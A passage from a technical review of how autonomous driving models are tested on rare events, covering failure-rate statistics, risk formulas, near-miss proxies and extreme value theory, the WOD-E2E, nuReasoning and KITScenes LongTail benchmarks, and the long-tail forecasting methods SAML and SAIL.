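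If a model passes 74% of 300 rare scenes before fine-tuning and 89% afterwards, the intervals are roughly 69–79% and 85–93%. The 15-point improvement has a margin of about 6 points if the two tests use separate scenes, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Using the same scenes for both tests usually narrows the margin. However, 300 clips cut from 30 drives contain less information than 300 clips from separate drives, because clips from one drive tend to share weather, roads and traffic.

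The formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. If 300 scenes produce no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. For a failure rate of one in a million, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) finds that estimating the rate to within about half its value takes 15 to 20 million trials.

### Comparing two small counts

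Suppose an old model has 12 crashes in 10 million miles and an adapted model has 4 in the same distance. This looks like a threefold improvement, but both counts are small. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) gives the fact that makes an exact comparison possible. Once the total of two independent Poisson counts is fixed, here at 16, the share belonging to one of them follows a binomial distribution. The comparison then takes three steps:

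1. The adapted model's share of the crashes is 4/16, or 25%.
2. An exact 95% binomial interval for that share runs from 7.3% to 52.4%.
3. Each limit $p$ converts to a ratio of crash rates through $p/(1-p)$, as *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) explains. The ratio lies between 0.08 and 1.10.

The adapted model's crash rate could be anywhere from a twelfth of the old model's to slightly above it. If both models drove twice as far and had 8 and 24 crashes, the interval would shrink to 0.13–0.77 and the improvement would be clear. When the models drive different distances, the ratio of their crash counts has to be divided by the ratio of their distances.

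### From pass rates to risk

A pass rate becomes an estimate of risk only in combination with two other numbers for each situation $s$:

$$R = \sum_s e_s \, p_s \, h_s$$

Here $e_s$ is how often a car meets the situation, $p_s$ is the probability that the system fails in it, and $h_s$ is the average harm from a failure. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same calculation as an integral over every scenario in the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to drive itself).

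If a car meets a situation 10 times per million miles, a pass rate of 74% means 2.6 failures per million miles, and raising the pass rate to 89% reduces that to 1.1. If one failure in ten injures somebody, injuries from this situation fall from 0.26 to 0.11 per million miles. For comparison, Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers across all situations is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles.

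The frequency of encounters may be less certain than the pass rate. If the figure of 10 comes from counting 10 encounters in a million miles of recordings, its 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4. Even if the pass rate were exactly 89%, the failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0 per million miles.

A small increase in failures during ordinary driving can also cancel the reduction of 1.5 failures per million miles. At the Michigan rate given earlier, one lane change ahead of the car every five miles, a car encounters 200,000 lane changes per million miles. If fine-tuning adds 7.5 failures per million lane changes, the whole gain is lost. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate that high takes 400,000 lane changes without a failure, so a test on a few hundred ordinary scenes could not detect the damage.

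BMW used a more detailed version of the formula for its approved Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate the injury rate for a short-lived scenario, such as an abrupt cut-in, as

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

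Data from customer cars give an estimate of the scenario's frequency $\lambda_s$. The probability $p_b$ of hazardous behaviour, such as braking late, depends on the driving system. Simulations or simplified formulas give the probability $p_c$ that this behaviour leads to a collision, and accident statistics and crash simulations give the probability $p_i$ that the collision causes an injury. For each level of injury severity, the total injury rate over all scenarios has to be lower than human drivers' rate by a safety factor.

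Testing components separately can reduce the data needed. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their errors are independent, the car is estimated to fail to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take around 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. But if heavy spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter per thousand, the true failure rate is about a hundred times the estimate.

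Upper bounds on failure rates can mislead when a developer combines them. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 equally common situations 300 times each and sees no failures. The upper bound for each situation is 1%, so averaging the bounds gives 1% overall, while pooling all 300,000 tests gives 0.001%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. They recommend starting from an honest estimate based on what is already known.

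### Scores on hand-picked scenes

A test set normally contains about as many scenes of each type as its makers could find or wanted to include. Its average score therefore weights situations by their share of the test set, which can be very different from their share of driving. Here are two invented models tested on equal numbers of two kinds of scene:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Model A passes | Model A failures per million miles | Model B passes | Model B failures per million miles |
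|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer overrides a red light | 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Close cut-in | 50 | 85% | 7.5 | 95% | 2.5 |
| Average score or total failures | | 90% | 7.55 | 85% | 2.75 |

Model A has the better score but nearly three times as many failures. The same problem occurs within each row, where a pass rate of 85% is too pessimistic for the road if the test cut-ins have smaller gaps than real ones. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore calls for the frequency of each type of scenario and the probability of each specific version, along with a tolerable rate for each severity of harm. *TeraSim* (2025) makes the same criticism of crash rates that developers calculate from predefined scenarios.

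Covering more scenarios doesn't solve this. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could fix hundreds of these bugs and barely reduce the risk of failure.

Hand-picked scenes are still useful for finding faults. If 10,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 types of scenario, each type gets 100 tests, even one that occurs only once in 10,000 encounters. Random driving with the same number of encounters would include that type only about once. Random driving would find a fault sooner, however, in a situation that made up a tenth of encounters, because it would test that situation about 1,000 times.

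Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran both kinds of test in simulation on the open-source system Autoware.Universe. It passed 6 of 14 scenarios according to their abstract and 8 according to their introduction. They estimated its crash rate, which can't be calculated from either pass count, in simulated traffic modelled on real driving. They used importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more frequent, then corrected for this in the estimate. The result was about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate.

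### Proxies for crashes

Developers can also count events that are more common than crashes and probably related to them, such as encounters with a short time to collision. This measure assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds and directions, which drivers rarely do when a crash is close. In the Waymo cut-in described earlier, time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds and the car simply slowed down. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Simulating the Unseen* that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely and that the relation between time to collision and crashes changes with the context and the threshold. They consider such measures reliable for ranking danger but not for calculating absolute risk.

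Hard braking is easy to record, but using it as a proxy for crashes assumes that both have the same causes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking in cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after accounting for road type, ramps and lanes.

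The relation between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California, with coefficients of 0.23 and 0.02 on the logarithm of the braking rate. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as much hard braking would correspond to about 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. A developer could use hard braking to find dangerous roads, but could not convert a braking count into a crash rate. The study compared roads, and comparing driving models is harder because a model that brakes too late, or not at all, may record fewer hard stops than a safer one.

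Using near misses in place of crashes requires a similar assumption. Li, Shahane and colleagues cite two conditions: near misses and crashes must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. Fine-tuning could break that correlation by teaching a model to avoid mild near misses while leaving its worst failures unchanged.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate how likely a crash is, which a count of near misses does not show (*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, 2026). It fits a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extends it to the point of collision. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) take the lowest time to collision in each encounter and reverse its sign, so that higher values are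 more dangerous. They then keep only values above a threshold $u$. With $u = -1.1$ seconds, these are the encounters that came within 1.1 seconds of a collision.

If the threshold is high enough, the amount $y$ by which an encounter exceeds it approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ come from the data. A crash has a time to collision of zero, so its excess is $-u$, and the probability that an encounter past the threshold becomes a crash is $R = (1 - \xi u/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$. If $m$ such encounters occur in $t$ hours, the expected number of crashes in $T$ hours is $R\,m\,T/t$.

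This only works if the curve keeps its shape all the way to a collision, where there are almost no data to check it. With $u = -1.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, one in 96 of these near misses becomes a crash if the shape parameter is −0.1, one in 740 if it is −0.2, and one in 21,000 if it is −0.25. At −0.3 none do, because the curve ends before it reaches a collision. When Liu, Prato and Markkula repeated the same simulated hour five times at one junction, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04.

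The method was tested at five junctions in Leeds, using a traffic simulator that had learned from over 1,000 hours of real driving. The average prediction from five separate runs fell within the 95% interval for the police-recorded annual crash rate at all five junctions. Fitting one curve to the pooled near misses from the five runs gave a rate within that interval at only three junctions, and a rule-based simulator with default settings did so at none. Counting crashes in the learned simulator was far less accurate, giving 47,304 a year at a junction where the recorded rate was 2.67.

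The result is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. One junction had a single crash in three years, so any prediction between 0.01 and 1.86 crashes a year counted as correct there. The paper's printed formula also omits $m$, the number of near misses past the threshold. If the calculations omitted it too, including it would raise the predictions and could move some outside their intervals.

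Extreme value theory also depends on near misses occurring. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that risky states that never develop into a conflict don't enter the tail. A car that follows too closely for a thousand miles behind drivers who never brake hard adds nothing to the tail. A fleet that has never encountered a burning vehicle has no near misses with one, and its near misses from cut-ins can't show how it would respond to one.

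## Test sets made of rare scenes

Developers can use other people's recordings to test a model on events their own cars have never encountered, such as a burning vehicle. Research groups search large driving archives for unusual scenes, gather them into a test set and score the path a model plans in each. The results depend on which scenes the groups consider unusual and how they score dangerous plans.

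### How Waymo found the scenes in WOD-E2E

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these test sets, which Waymo released in 2025 and presented at CVPR 2026. The set has 4,021 segments, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds add up to 22.3 hours. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight on), and has to plan the next five seconds of driving.

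Waymo's software had already labelled the road users, their movements and the map in its driving logs. Xu and colleagues wrote rules that search these labels for ten kinds of scene: construction zones, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris or animals on the road, special vehicles such as ambulances, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, and others. The rules are fairly specific, so the cyclist group, for example, requires a cyclist losing control nearby or a group of cyclists. For the eleventh group, Spotlight, they used Gemini to search for particular unusual objects and then picked challenging scenes by hand.

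In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, which gives the paper's headline figure of 0.03% of miles for all eleven groups together. At that rate, a car driving 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so the scenes as a class are much more common than the one-in-a-million lane change that causes a crash. *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, Waymo's web page for the associated competition, gives 0.003%, but the mileage in the paper supports 0.03%.

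### The Rater Feedback Score

The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and a single reference path. It penalises a driver who passes an obstacle on the left when the reference passes on the right. The PDM Score avoids this but needs the position of every obstacle, which is hard to define for a flock of birds, and it penalises leaving the road even to avoid a crash. Xu and colleagues therefore based their Rater Feedback Score (RFS) on human judgement. It works as follows:

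1. Labellers choose the critical moment in a segment, when the event is visible and the recorded car has just begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software narrows these down, usually to fewer than 12, and labellers pick three, including at least one good one.
3. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and labellers can deduct more for combined faults.
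4. Around each rated path's position at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds lies a rectangular trust region. At 11 m/s (25 mph) or more, it extends 4 m ahead and behind and 1 m to each side at the 3-second mark, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at the 5-second mark. These limits shrink at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 m/s.
5. A plan inside the region gets the rated path's points $s$. Outside it, the points fall off exponentially:

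$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the plan's distance from the rated path, lengthways or sideways, and $\tau$ is the corresponding limit. At each mark, the plan receives its highest result among the three rated paths. The score is the average of the results at the two marks, with a minimum of 4. Waymo's leaderboard then averages the scores over the eleven groups.

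The Waymo cut-in described earlier can serve as an example, with invented ratings. At the end of the merge, the gap is 5.0 m and the closing speed is 4.4 m/s. The example assumes that the Waymo car is travelling at 11 m/s and the other car holds its speed. Raters give 10 points to a path that brakes at once at 3 m/s², which leaves a gap of 1.8 m. A model plans to brake equally hard but one second later, which puts the car 4.4 m too far forward at both 3 and 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, $m = 4.4/4.0 = 1.1$ and the plan gets $10 \times 0.1^{0.1} = 7.9$ points. At 5 seconds, 4.4 m is within the limit of 7.2 m, so the plan gets 10. Its final score is 9.0.

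That plan drives into the other car. So does one that brakes half a second late, and it scores a full 10. The lengthways limits are generous because Waymo allows for the difficulty of judging depth from camera images, but they are about as long as the gaps in a close cut-in. (Waymo's competition page describes matching a plan to the closest rated path, where the paper takes the highest result. Under that rule, the late plan would lose points if raters had also marked down a similar late path.)

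By the moment chosen for scoring, the recorded car has already begun to respond. Its recent motion may therefore show that it is braking, and a model can score well by continuing to brake. This makes RFS better suited to testing whether a model chooses a sensible manoeuvre around a fallen scooter than to testing whether it would have detected the danger half a second sooner.

Because no plan can score below 4, the scores also don't show how bad the worst plans are. A model that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, and so does one that drives into a pedestrian far from any rated path. An average of 8.1 could come from scoring 8.1 in every scene, or from scoring 10 in 68% of scenes and 4 in the rest.

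### Distance error and the best current scores

Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between distance error and RFS across 19 submissions, and some models ranked near the top on one measure but much lower on the other. The relation looks closer in a more recent comparison of ten systems in *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), where the rank correlation between low distance error and high RFS is 0.83. Part of this agreement results from how distance error is defined, since Waymo's leaderboard measures distance from the highest-rated path.

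The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a simulation in which the car followed each rated path while surrounding traffic reacted. In 82% of cases, the path with the best RFS was also the best by measures such as collisions and progress, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest distance error. This supports the raters' judgement but does not test the trust regions, because the car followed the rated paths themselves and not a model's approximation of them.

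The highest published score is 8.135, from Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and left the model unchanged. A small added controller adjusts how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. GGDriver, a much smaller network trained only to imitate, is close behind. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079 for the larger version of its vision-language model and gives separate results for the Spotlight scenes:

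| System | RFS, all groups | RFS, Spotlight | Distance error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | 8.135 | not reported | not reported |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | not reported | 2.68 m |
| DriveMA, smaller version | 8.060 | 7.251 | below 2.65 m |
| RAP | 8.043 | 7.204 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 6.893 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 | 3.57 m |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 6.654 | 2.99 m |
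| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 6.944 | 2.96 m |

The top systems' average scores differ very little. If scene scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the first two systems. A scene-by-scene comparison would be more precise, but it can't be made from the published averages.

### nuReasoning

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, let a language model make the first selection. They cut logs from Motional, a company developing robotaxis, into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds and showed the front-camera images to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It described each scene and the car's behaviour, listed anything unusual, judged the danger and rarity, and gave a score from 1 to 10:

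- 1–2: routine driving
- 3–4: something unusual that does not affect the car
- 5–6: something unusual that makes the car slow, yield or change its path
- 7–8: elevated risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change
- 9–10: an extremely rare event, such as an imminent collision

Human experts checked the clips that Gemini scored 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them. They didn't check clips with lower scores, so this rate doesn't measure how many rare events Gemini missed. The dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, about 105 hours, with 1,000 of them in a private test set.

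Most importantly, the unusual element must change what the recorded car does. This excludes irrelevant curiosities, such as a horse in a field beside the road, but it may also exclude hazards that the recorded driver failed to notice, which would be especially useful in a safety test. Few of the clips are very dangerous. Clips scored 5–6 make up 81.3% of the dataset, and those scored 9–10 only 0.4%, or about 80 clips. Huang and colleagues divided each score range evenly among the splits, so the test set has about four clips scored 9–10.

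Their planning score is a weighted sum of progress (0.3), comfort (0.2) and resemblance to the recorded driver (0.5), multiplied by separate scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Unlike RFS, it can fall to zero for a collision.

### KITScenes LongTail

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, introduce a German collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes, recorded over two years around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. According to Sahota, in *Visualize Rare Driving Scenarios with FiftyOne*, the public release has only 103 scenes, 100 for testing and three as worked examples for prompting a model. Experts explained the right course of action in their own language (English, Spanish or Chinese), but only the three examples include these explanations.

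Wagner and colleagues score each plan by comparing it with three reference paths for the scene. A plan that matches the expert's path gets up to 10 points, one with the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the instruction gets 4. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5, one that leaves the road gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0. Plans lose up to 2 points for rough or winding driving. In a test on simulated drives, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop results, compared with −0.45 for distance error (negative because a larger error is worse).

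The best model tested, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06. Its median was 3.5, the same as the score for a plan that matches no reference. The expert's own actions, replayed through a simple model of the car, averaged 5.93, so part of the gap between the model's average and 10 comes from the scoring and the conversion of actions into paths.

The explanations that models wrote often didn't match their plans. The planned path included every stated action in only 3–50% of scenes, depending on the model. Turning the stated actions directly into a path improved the score for eight of ten models, but the two Alpamayo models scored better with their own planned paths. A sensible explanation of a rare scene is therefore weak evidence that the car will handle it well.

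### What counts as rare

These collections use "rare" in different senses, sometimes within the same dataset:

| Definition | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency in driving logs | KITScenes LongTail includes night driving because 88% of scenes in nuScenes, an older dataset, are by day | Common situations with rare outcomes |
| Unusual objects | The search for particular objects in WOD-E2E's Spotlight group | Familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement |
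| Judgement by people or a language model | The 1–10 score in nuReasoning | Hazards that nobody in the recording reacted to |
| Failures of the model under test | Scenes in which a planner scores zero | Failures outside the scenes already collected |

The frequency below which a scene counts as rare varies widely between test sets. Night driving makes up about 12% of nuScenes, while all the scenes that fit WOD-E2E's criteria make up 0.03% of Waymo's miles. The 0.03% also depends on Waymo's search rules, because Xu and colleagues decided which situations to look for and then measured how much driving matched.

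*DriveTTO* (2026) uses the last definition. Its method adds candidate paths to those a planner proposes. On NAVSIM, the original planners scored zero in 1.63% of scenes on average. The method rescued 51.35% of these failures, but the overall rate of zero scores fell by less than a third, to 1.13%. If both averages cover the same planners equally, the method must have introduced new failures in roughly 0.3% of scenes. A test set made only of the old failures would have shown the rescues but not the new failures. It would also suit only the planner whose failures it contains, since another planner may fail in different scenes.

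### How the choice changes the ranking

WOD-E2E offers the cleanest comparison because the models and scoring stay the same while the type of scene changes. Averaged over all groups, Poutine ranks first, followed by FROST-Drive, UniPlan and AutoVLA. On the Spotlight scenes, FROST-Drive ranks first and AutoVLA moves from last to second, ahead of Poutine. A developer who cared most about strange objects would therefore choose FROST-Drive, even though Poutine has the better overall average.

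Rankings also change between datasets. RAP beats DrivoR, the small planner GGDriver is based on, by 8.04 to 7.78 on WOD-E2E. On a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes that includes artificially shifted starting positions, DrivoR beats RAP by 48.3 to 39.6. Huang and colleagues trained one version of their planner on NAVSIM and another on nuReasoning. Each version did better on the test set that matched its training data, so neither result alone would show which one drives better.

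Alpamayo 1.5 shows how much the scoring matters. On KITScenes LongTail it easily beat UniAD, an older end-to-end model, 4.69 to 3.29. On nuReasoning it lost to UniAD, 50.5 to 55.7, although its collision score was slightly better (90.3 against 88.9). It lost mainly because its driving resembled the recorded driver's less (33.8 against 48.8). UniAD, unlike Alpamayo, had also trained on nuReasoning data, so the definition of rarity is only one of several possible reasons for the reversal.

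### Open loops, small samples and reused scenes

All three datasets score plans in open loop, so they can't show whether a car recovers from its own small errors. Seo and Joa found that removing Alpamayo's written reasoning reduced its open-loop error by 3.3% but increased at-fault collisions from 13 to 21 in 300 closed-loop simulator scenes. Those counts are too small to establish that the reasoning prevents crashes, but the lower open-loop error did not lead to better driving.

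Small samples make rankings unstable even within one dataset. The model in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) beat RAP by 7.96 to 7.91 on 438 validation scenes from WOD-E2E, but lost to it by 7.74 to 8.04 on the test set. The reversal may be due to chance, or the model may have adapted to the places in the validation data, since some cities appear only in the test set.

None of the datasets includes the frequency of each type of scene, which a developer needs to estimate risk from a pass rate. WOD-E2E includes only a combined frequency of 0.03% for all types. Wagner and colleagues chose routes with many construction zones, and Huang and colleagues state that their score ranges don't reflect routine driving. A developer therefore can't convert an RFS of 8.1 into crashes per million miles.

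Test scenes also become less useful as developers reuse them. *UniUGP* (2025) combines WOD-E2E with several other collections of hazards and accidents, including Lost and Found and StreetHazards, and processes them for both training and evaluation. Seo and Joa trained their controller on 120 of WOD-E2E's rated validation scenes, and Poutine's developers used RFS itself as the training reward. Waymo's rules allow training on public data, and these uses are legitimate as long as the test scenes stay separate. But a model trained to maximise RFS may learn to exploit the metric's wide trust regions, and a mixture of public datasets used to train a later model may include scenes that another group uses for testing.

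Waymo guards against this by withholding the last eight seconds of each test segment and limiting each participant to six submissions every 30 days. Its *Challenges* page states that the leaderboards remain open although there is no formal competition in 2026. A participant can still make about 72 attempts a year on the same 1,505 scenes, and a team that publishes only its best attempt will tend to report a score that is partly due to luck.

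## Adapting prediction and planning models to rare recorded scenes

Most published experiments on rare scenes use nuScenes, which is older than the collections above and has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore. Researchers train a model on most of the scenes, test it on the rest, and compare its error on the hardest few percent with its error on the whole test set. SAML and SAIL, two recent systems, predict where other road users will go, and their training emphasises rare motions from the start. RoCA adapts an already trained planner, which computes the car's own path.

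### How SAML measures unusual motion

Rao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, object to the two usual ways of finding rare motions. Clustering produces groups that are hard to interpret, and selecting the motions that some model predicts badly builds in that model's biases. Their system, SAML, instead calculates a Tail Index from five properties of the observed motion, which on nuScenes covers the past two seconds:

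- Kinematic dynamism: how abruptly speed and heading change, measured partly by root-mean-square acceleration.
- Geometric complexity: how sharply the path bends.
- Temporal irregularity: how erratically the speed varies, as in stop-and-go traffic.
- Local interaction risk: the danger from individual neighbours.
- Global scene risk: how crowded and unsteady the surrounding traffic is, and how close its members are to colliding.

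One measure of local risk is the inverse of the time to collision. For a road user $i$ with neighbours $j$, positions $p$ and velocities $v$, it is

$$R = E_t\left[\max_j \frac{\big[-(v_j - v_i)\cdot(p_j - p_i)\big]_+}{\lVert p_j - p_i\rVert^2}\right]$$

where $[x]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $E_t$ is the average over the observed history. At the end of the Waymo cut-in described earlier, the gap was 5.0 m and the closing speed 4.4 m/s, which gives 0.88 per second. If $p$ refers to the centres of the cars, which are about 5 m further apart than their bumpers, the value is only 0.44. Averaging lowers it again, because the other car began the manoeuvre moving faster than the Waymo car.

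Two small neural networks compute the index from these measurements, one for a road user's own motion and one for its interactions. Every step is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the index would affect the forecasting error and adjust the networks accordingly. It couldn't make that calculation with a cluster number or a yes-or-no label.

### Inner and outer loops

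SAML's meta-learning uses a memory of prototypes. Each prototype is a typical feature vector for motions in one percentile band of the Tail Index. A training step works as follows:

1. The network converts a scene into a feature vector, measures its similarity to each prototype, and divides the scene among the categories in shares $g$.
2. It adjusts those shares to $g' = \lambda g + (1-\lambda)\,b_{\text{tail}}$, where $b_{\text{tail}}$ favours rare categories. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1 when some prototype matches well and close to 0 when none does.
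3. The inner loop updates only the prototypes $M$, through $M' = M - \alpha \nabla_M L_{\text{proto}}$. The loss $L_{\text{proto}}$ is low when the scene resembles the prototypes of the categories assigned to it.
4. The network adds the updated prototypes to its features and forecasts several paths. The outer loop then uses the forecasting error to update the network's other parameters.

(The paper's text describes step 2 as a response to a strong match with a rare prototype. Its formula shifts towards rare categories when the match is weak.)

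The inner loop doesn't require data on what the road user did next, so in principle it could run while a car drives. However, the experiments test SAML only on held-out scenes from the datasets it trained on. They don't measure how many examples it needs to learn a new kind of motion, although learning new tasks from few examples is the usual purpose of meta-learning.

### SAML's errors on its hardest cases

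Rao, Wang and colleagues tested SAML on nuScenes and on two motorway datasets, NGSIM from the United States and HighD from Germany. On nuScenes, it forecasts six seconds ahead. The table shows errors in metres for the best of five forecast paths, first averaged over the whole path and then at its end. Each system has its own worst cases, so the rows may describe different scenes.

| System | All samples | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
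|---|---|---|---|
| SAML | 1.18 / 2.34 | 4.21 / 9.41 | 6.21 / 14.72 |
| SAML, trained on half the data | 1.30 / 2.56 | 4.73 / 11.52 | 7.81 / 19.33 |
| AMD | 1.23 / 2.39 | 4.62 / 11.36 | 7.50 / 18.47 |
| UniTraj | 1.15 / 2.61 | 4.78 / 13.37 | 7.84 / 21.69 |

SAML's final error is 20% lower than AMD's on the worst 1% but only 2% lower overall, so the gain is concentrated in the cases its developers targeted. Most of this gain seems to come from the step that shifts unfamiliar scenes towards rare categories. Without that step, SAML's errors on the worst 1% rise to about 7.9 m and 19.2 m, slightly worse than AMD's. Removing the meta-learning loops increases them less.

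The remaining errors are very large. Even the best of five forecasts, chosen after the true path is known, is 14.7 m off after six seconds, which is of little use to a planner. The endpoint of SAML's single most likely path is off by an average of 6.33 m even across all samples.

On both motorway datasets, SAML was more accurate than the strongest competitor from three seconds onwards, but at one and two seconds its error was larger by less than 10 cm. Its failures on nuScenes included a car that reversed along a two-way road when SAML had predicted that it would drive forwards. In another scene, a car stood at an angle as if about to back into a parking space. SAML identified the situation as unusual and predicted that the car would reverse, but it moved forwards.

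### SAIL and the cost to common cases

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, define rare trajectories in three ways:

- Prediction error: how far off Trajectron++, an older forecasting model, is at the end of its best path.
- Collision risk: the highest inverse time to collision with any other road user at any moment.
- State complexity: a weighted sum of the greatest jerk (rate of change of acceleration) and the fastest rotation.

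All three depend on what happened after the forecast began, so SAIL has to learn to estimate them from the observed history.

After ten passes through the training data, SAIL clusters trajectories into five groups by their learned features, and it repeats the clustering every five passes as the features change. The groups serve as provisional labels for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to examples in the same group and different features to the rest. Without contrastive learning, the features of a few swerves could easily get mixed with those of thousands of cars keeping their lane.

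The contrastive training has two parts. One pairs each trajectory with a copy that SAIL has simplified, shifted, shortened or stripped of some points. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i w_i\, e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

where $s^+$ is the similarity between the trajectory and its copy, $s_i^-$ is its similarity to another trajectory, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The weights $w_i$ are largest for the trajectories that are easiest to confuse with it. The other part draws together trajectories from the same group and concentrates on the pairs that look least alike.

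Common-case accuracy does suffer slightly. These are average and final errors in metres for two-second forecasts on nuScenes, where the hardest samples are those on which Trajectron++ did worst:

| System | Hardest 1% | Hardest 5% | Other 95% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEND | 1.21 / 2.50 | 0.66 / 1.31 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| CSD | 1.06 / 2.22 | 0.59 / 1.18 | not reported | 0.18 / 0.30 |
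| SAIL | 1.02 / 1.58 | 0.56 / 0.98 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.23 |

On the common 95%, SAIL's average error is 2 cm higher than FEND's, although its final error is 1 cm lower. SAIL's reported overall average error of 0.17 is probably too low. Two other tables in the paper give 0.18, which is also the weighted average of the figures for the hardest 5% and the other 95%. In the overall average, a 2 cm loss on common cases therefore outweighs a 10 cm gain on rare ones. A 2 cm difference is unlikely to affect a planner, but a model that learns to handle a rare event and drives slightly worse everywhere else could also be worse on average.

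SAIL's advantage over CSD on the hardest 1% is large for final error, but its advantage in average error depends on the number of groups. Rao, Liao and colleagues chose five groups because that number gave the lowest errors on nuScenes. With seven, SAIL's average error was 1.12 m, higher than CSD's 1.06 m.

### Hard cases defined by a model's errors

Using Trajectron++ to choose the hard cases makes the test partly circular. A model's error on a sample reflects both the sample's difficulty and the model's own quirks, which another model won't fully share. Suppose two equally good models have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5. On the first model's worst 1% of samples, its errors average 2.7 standard deviations above its mean, while the second model's errors average only 1.3 above its own. The second model appears to halve the excess error without being any better, and choosing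 the samples by its errors would reverse the result.

Comparing SAIL with CSD avoids the worst of this problem, since neither model was used to select the samples. But competitors built on Trajectron++ probably share more of its weaknesses, which puts them at a disadvantage. SAIL also uses Trajectron++'s errors as a training target, so it learns to recognise the kind of sample that the test counts as hard.

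There is a good argument for using a model's errors to identify rare training samples. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that a small cluster isn't necessarily difficult to predict. Its method instead marks a sample as rare when the current model's error exceeds a threshold, and updates the selection as training proceeds. This focuses training on the samples that the model gets wrong. However, using the same criterion to select the test set causes problems.

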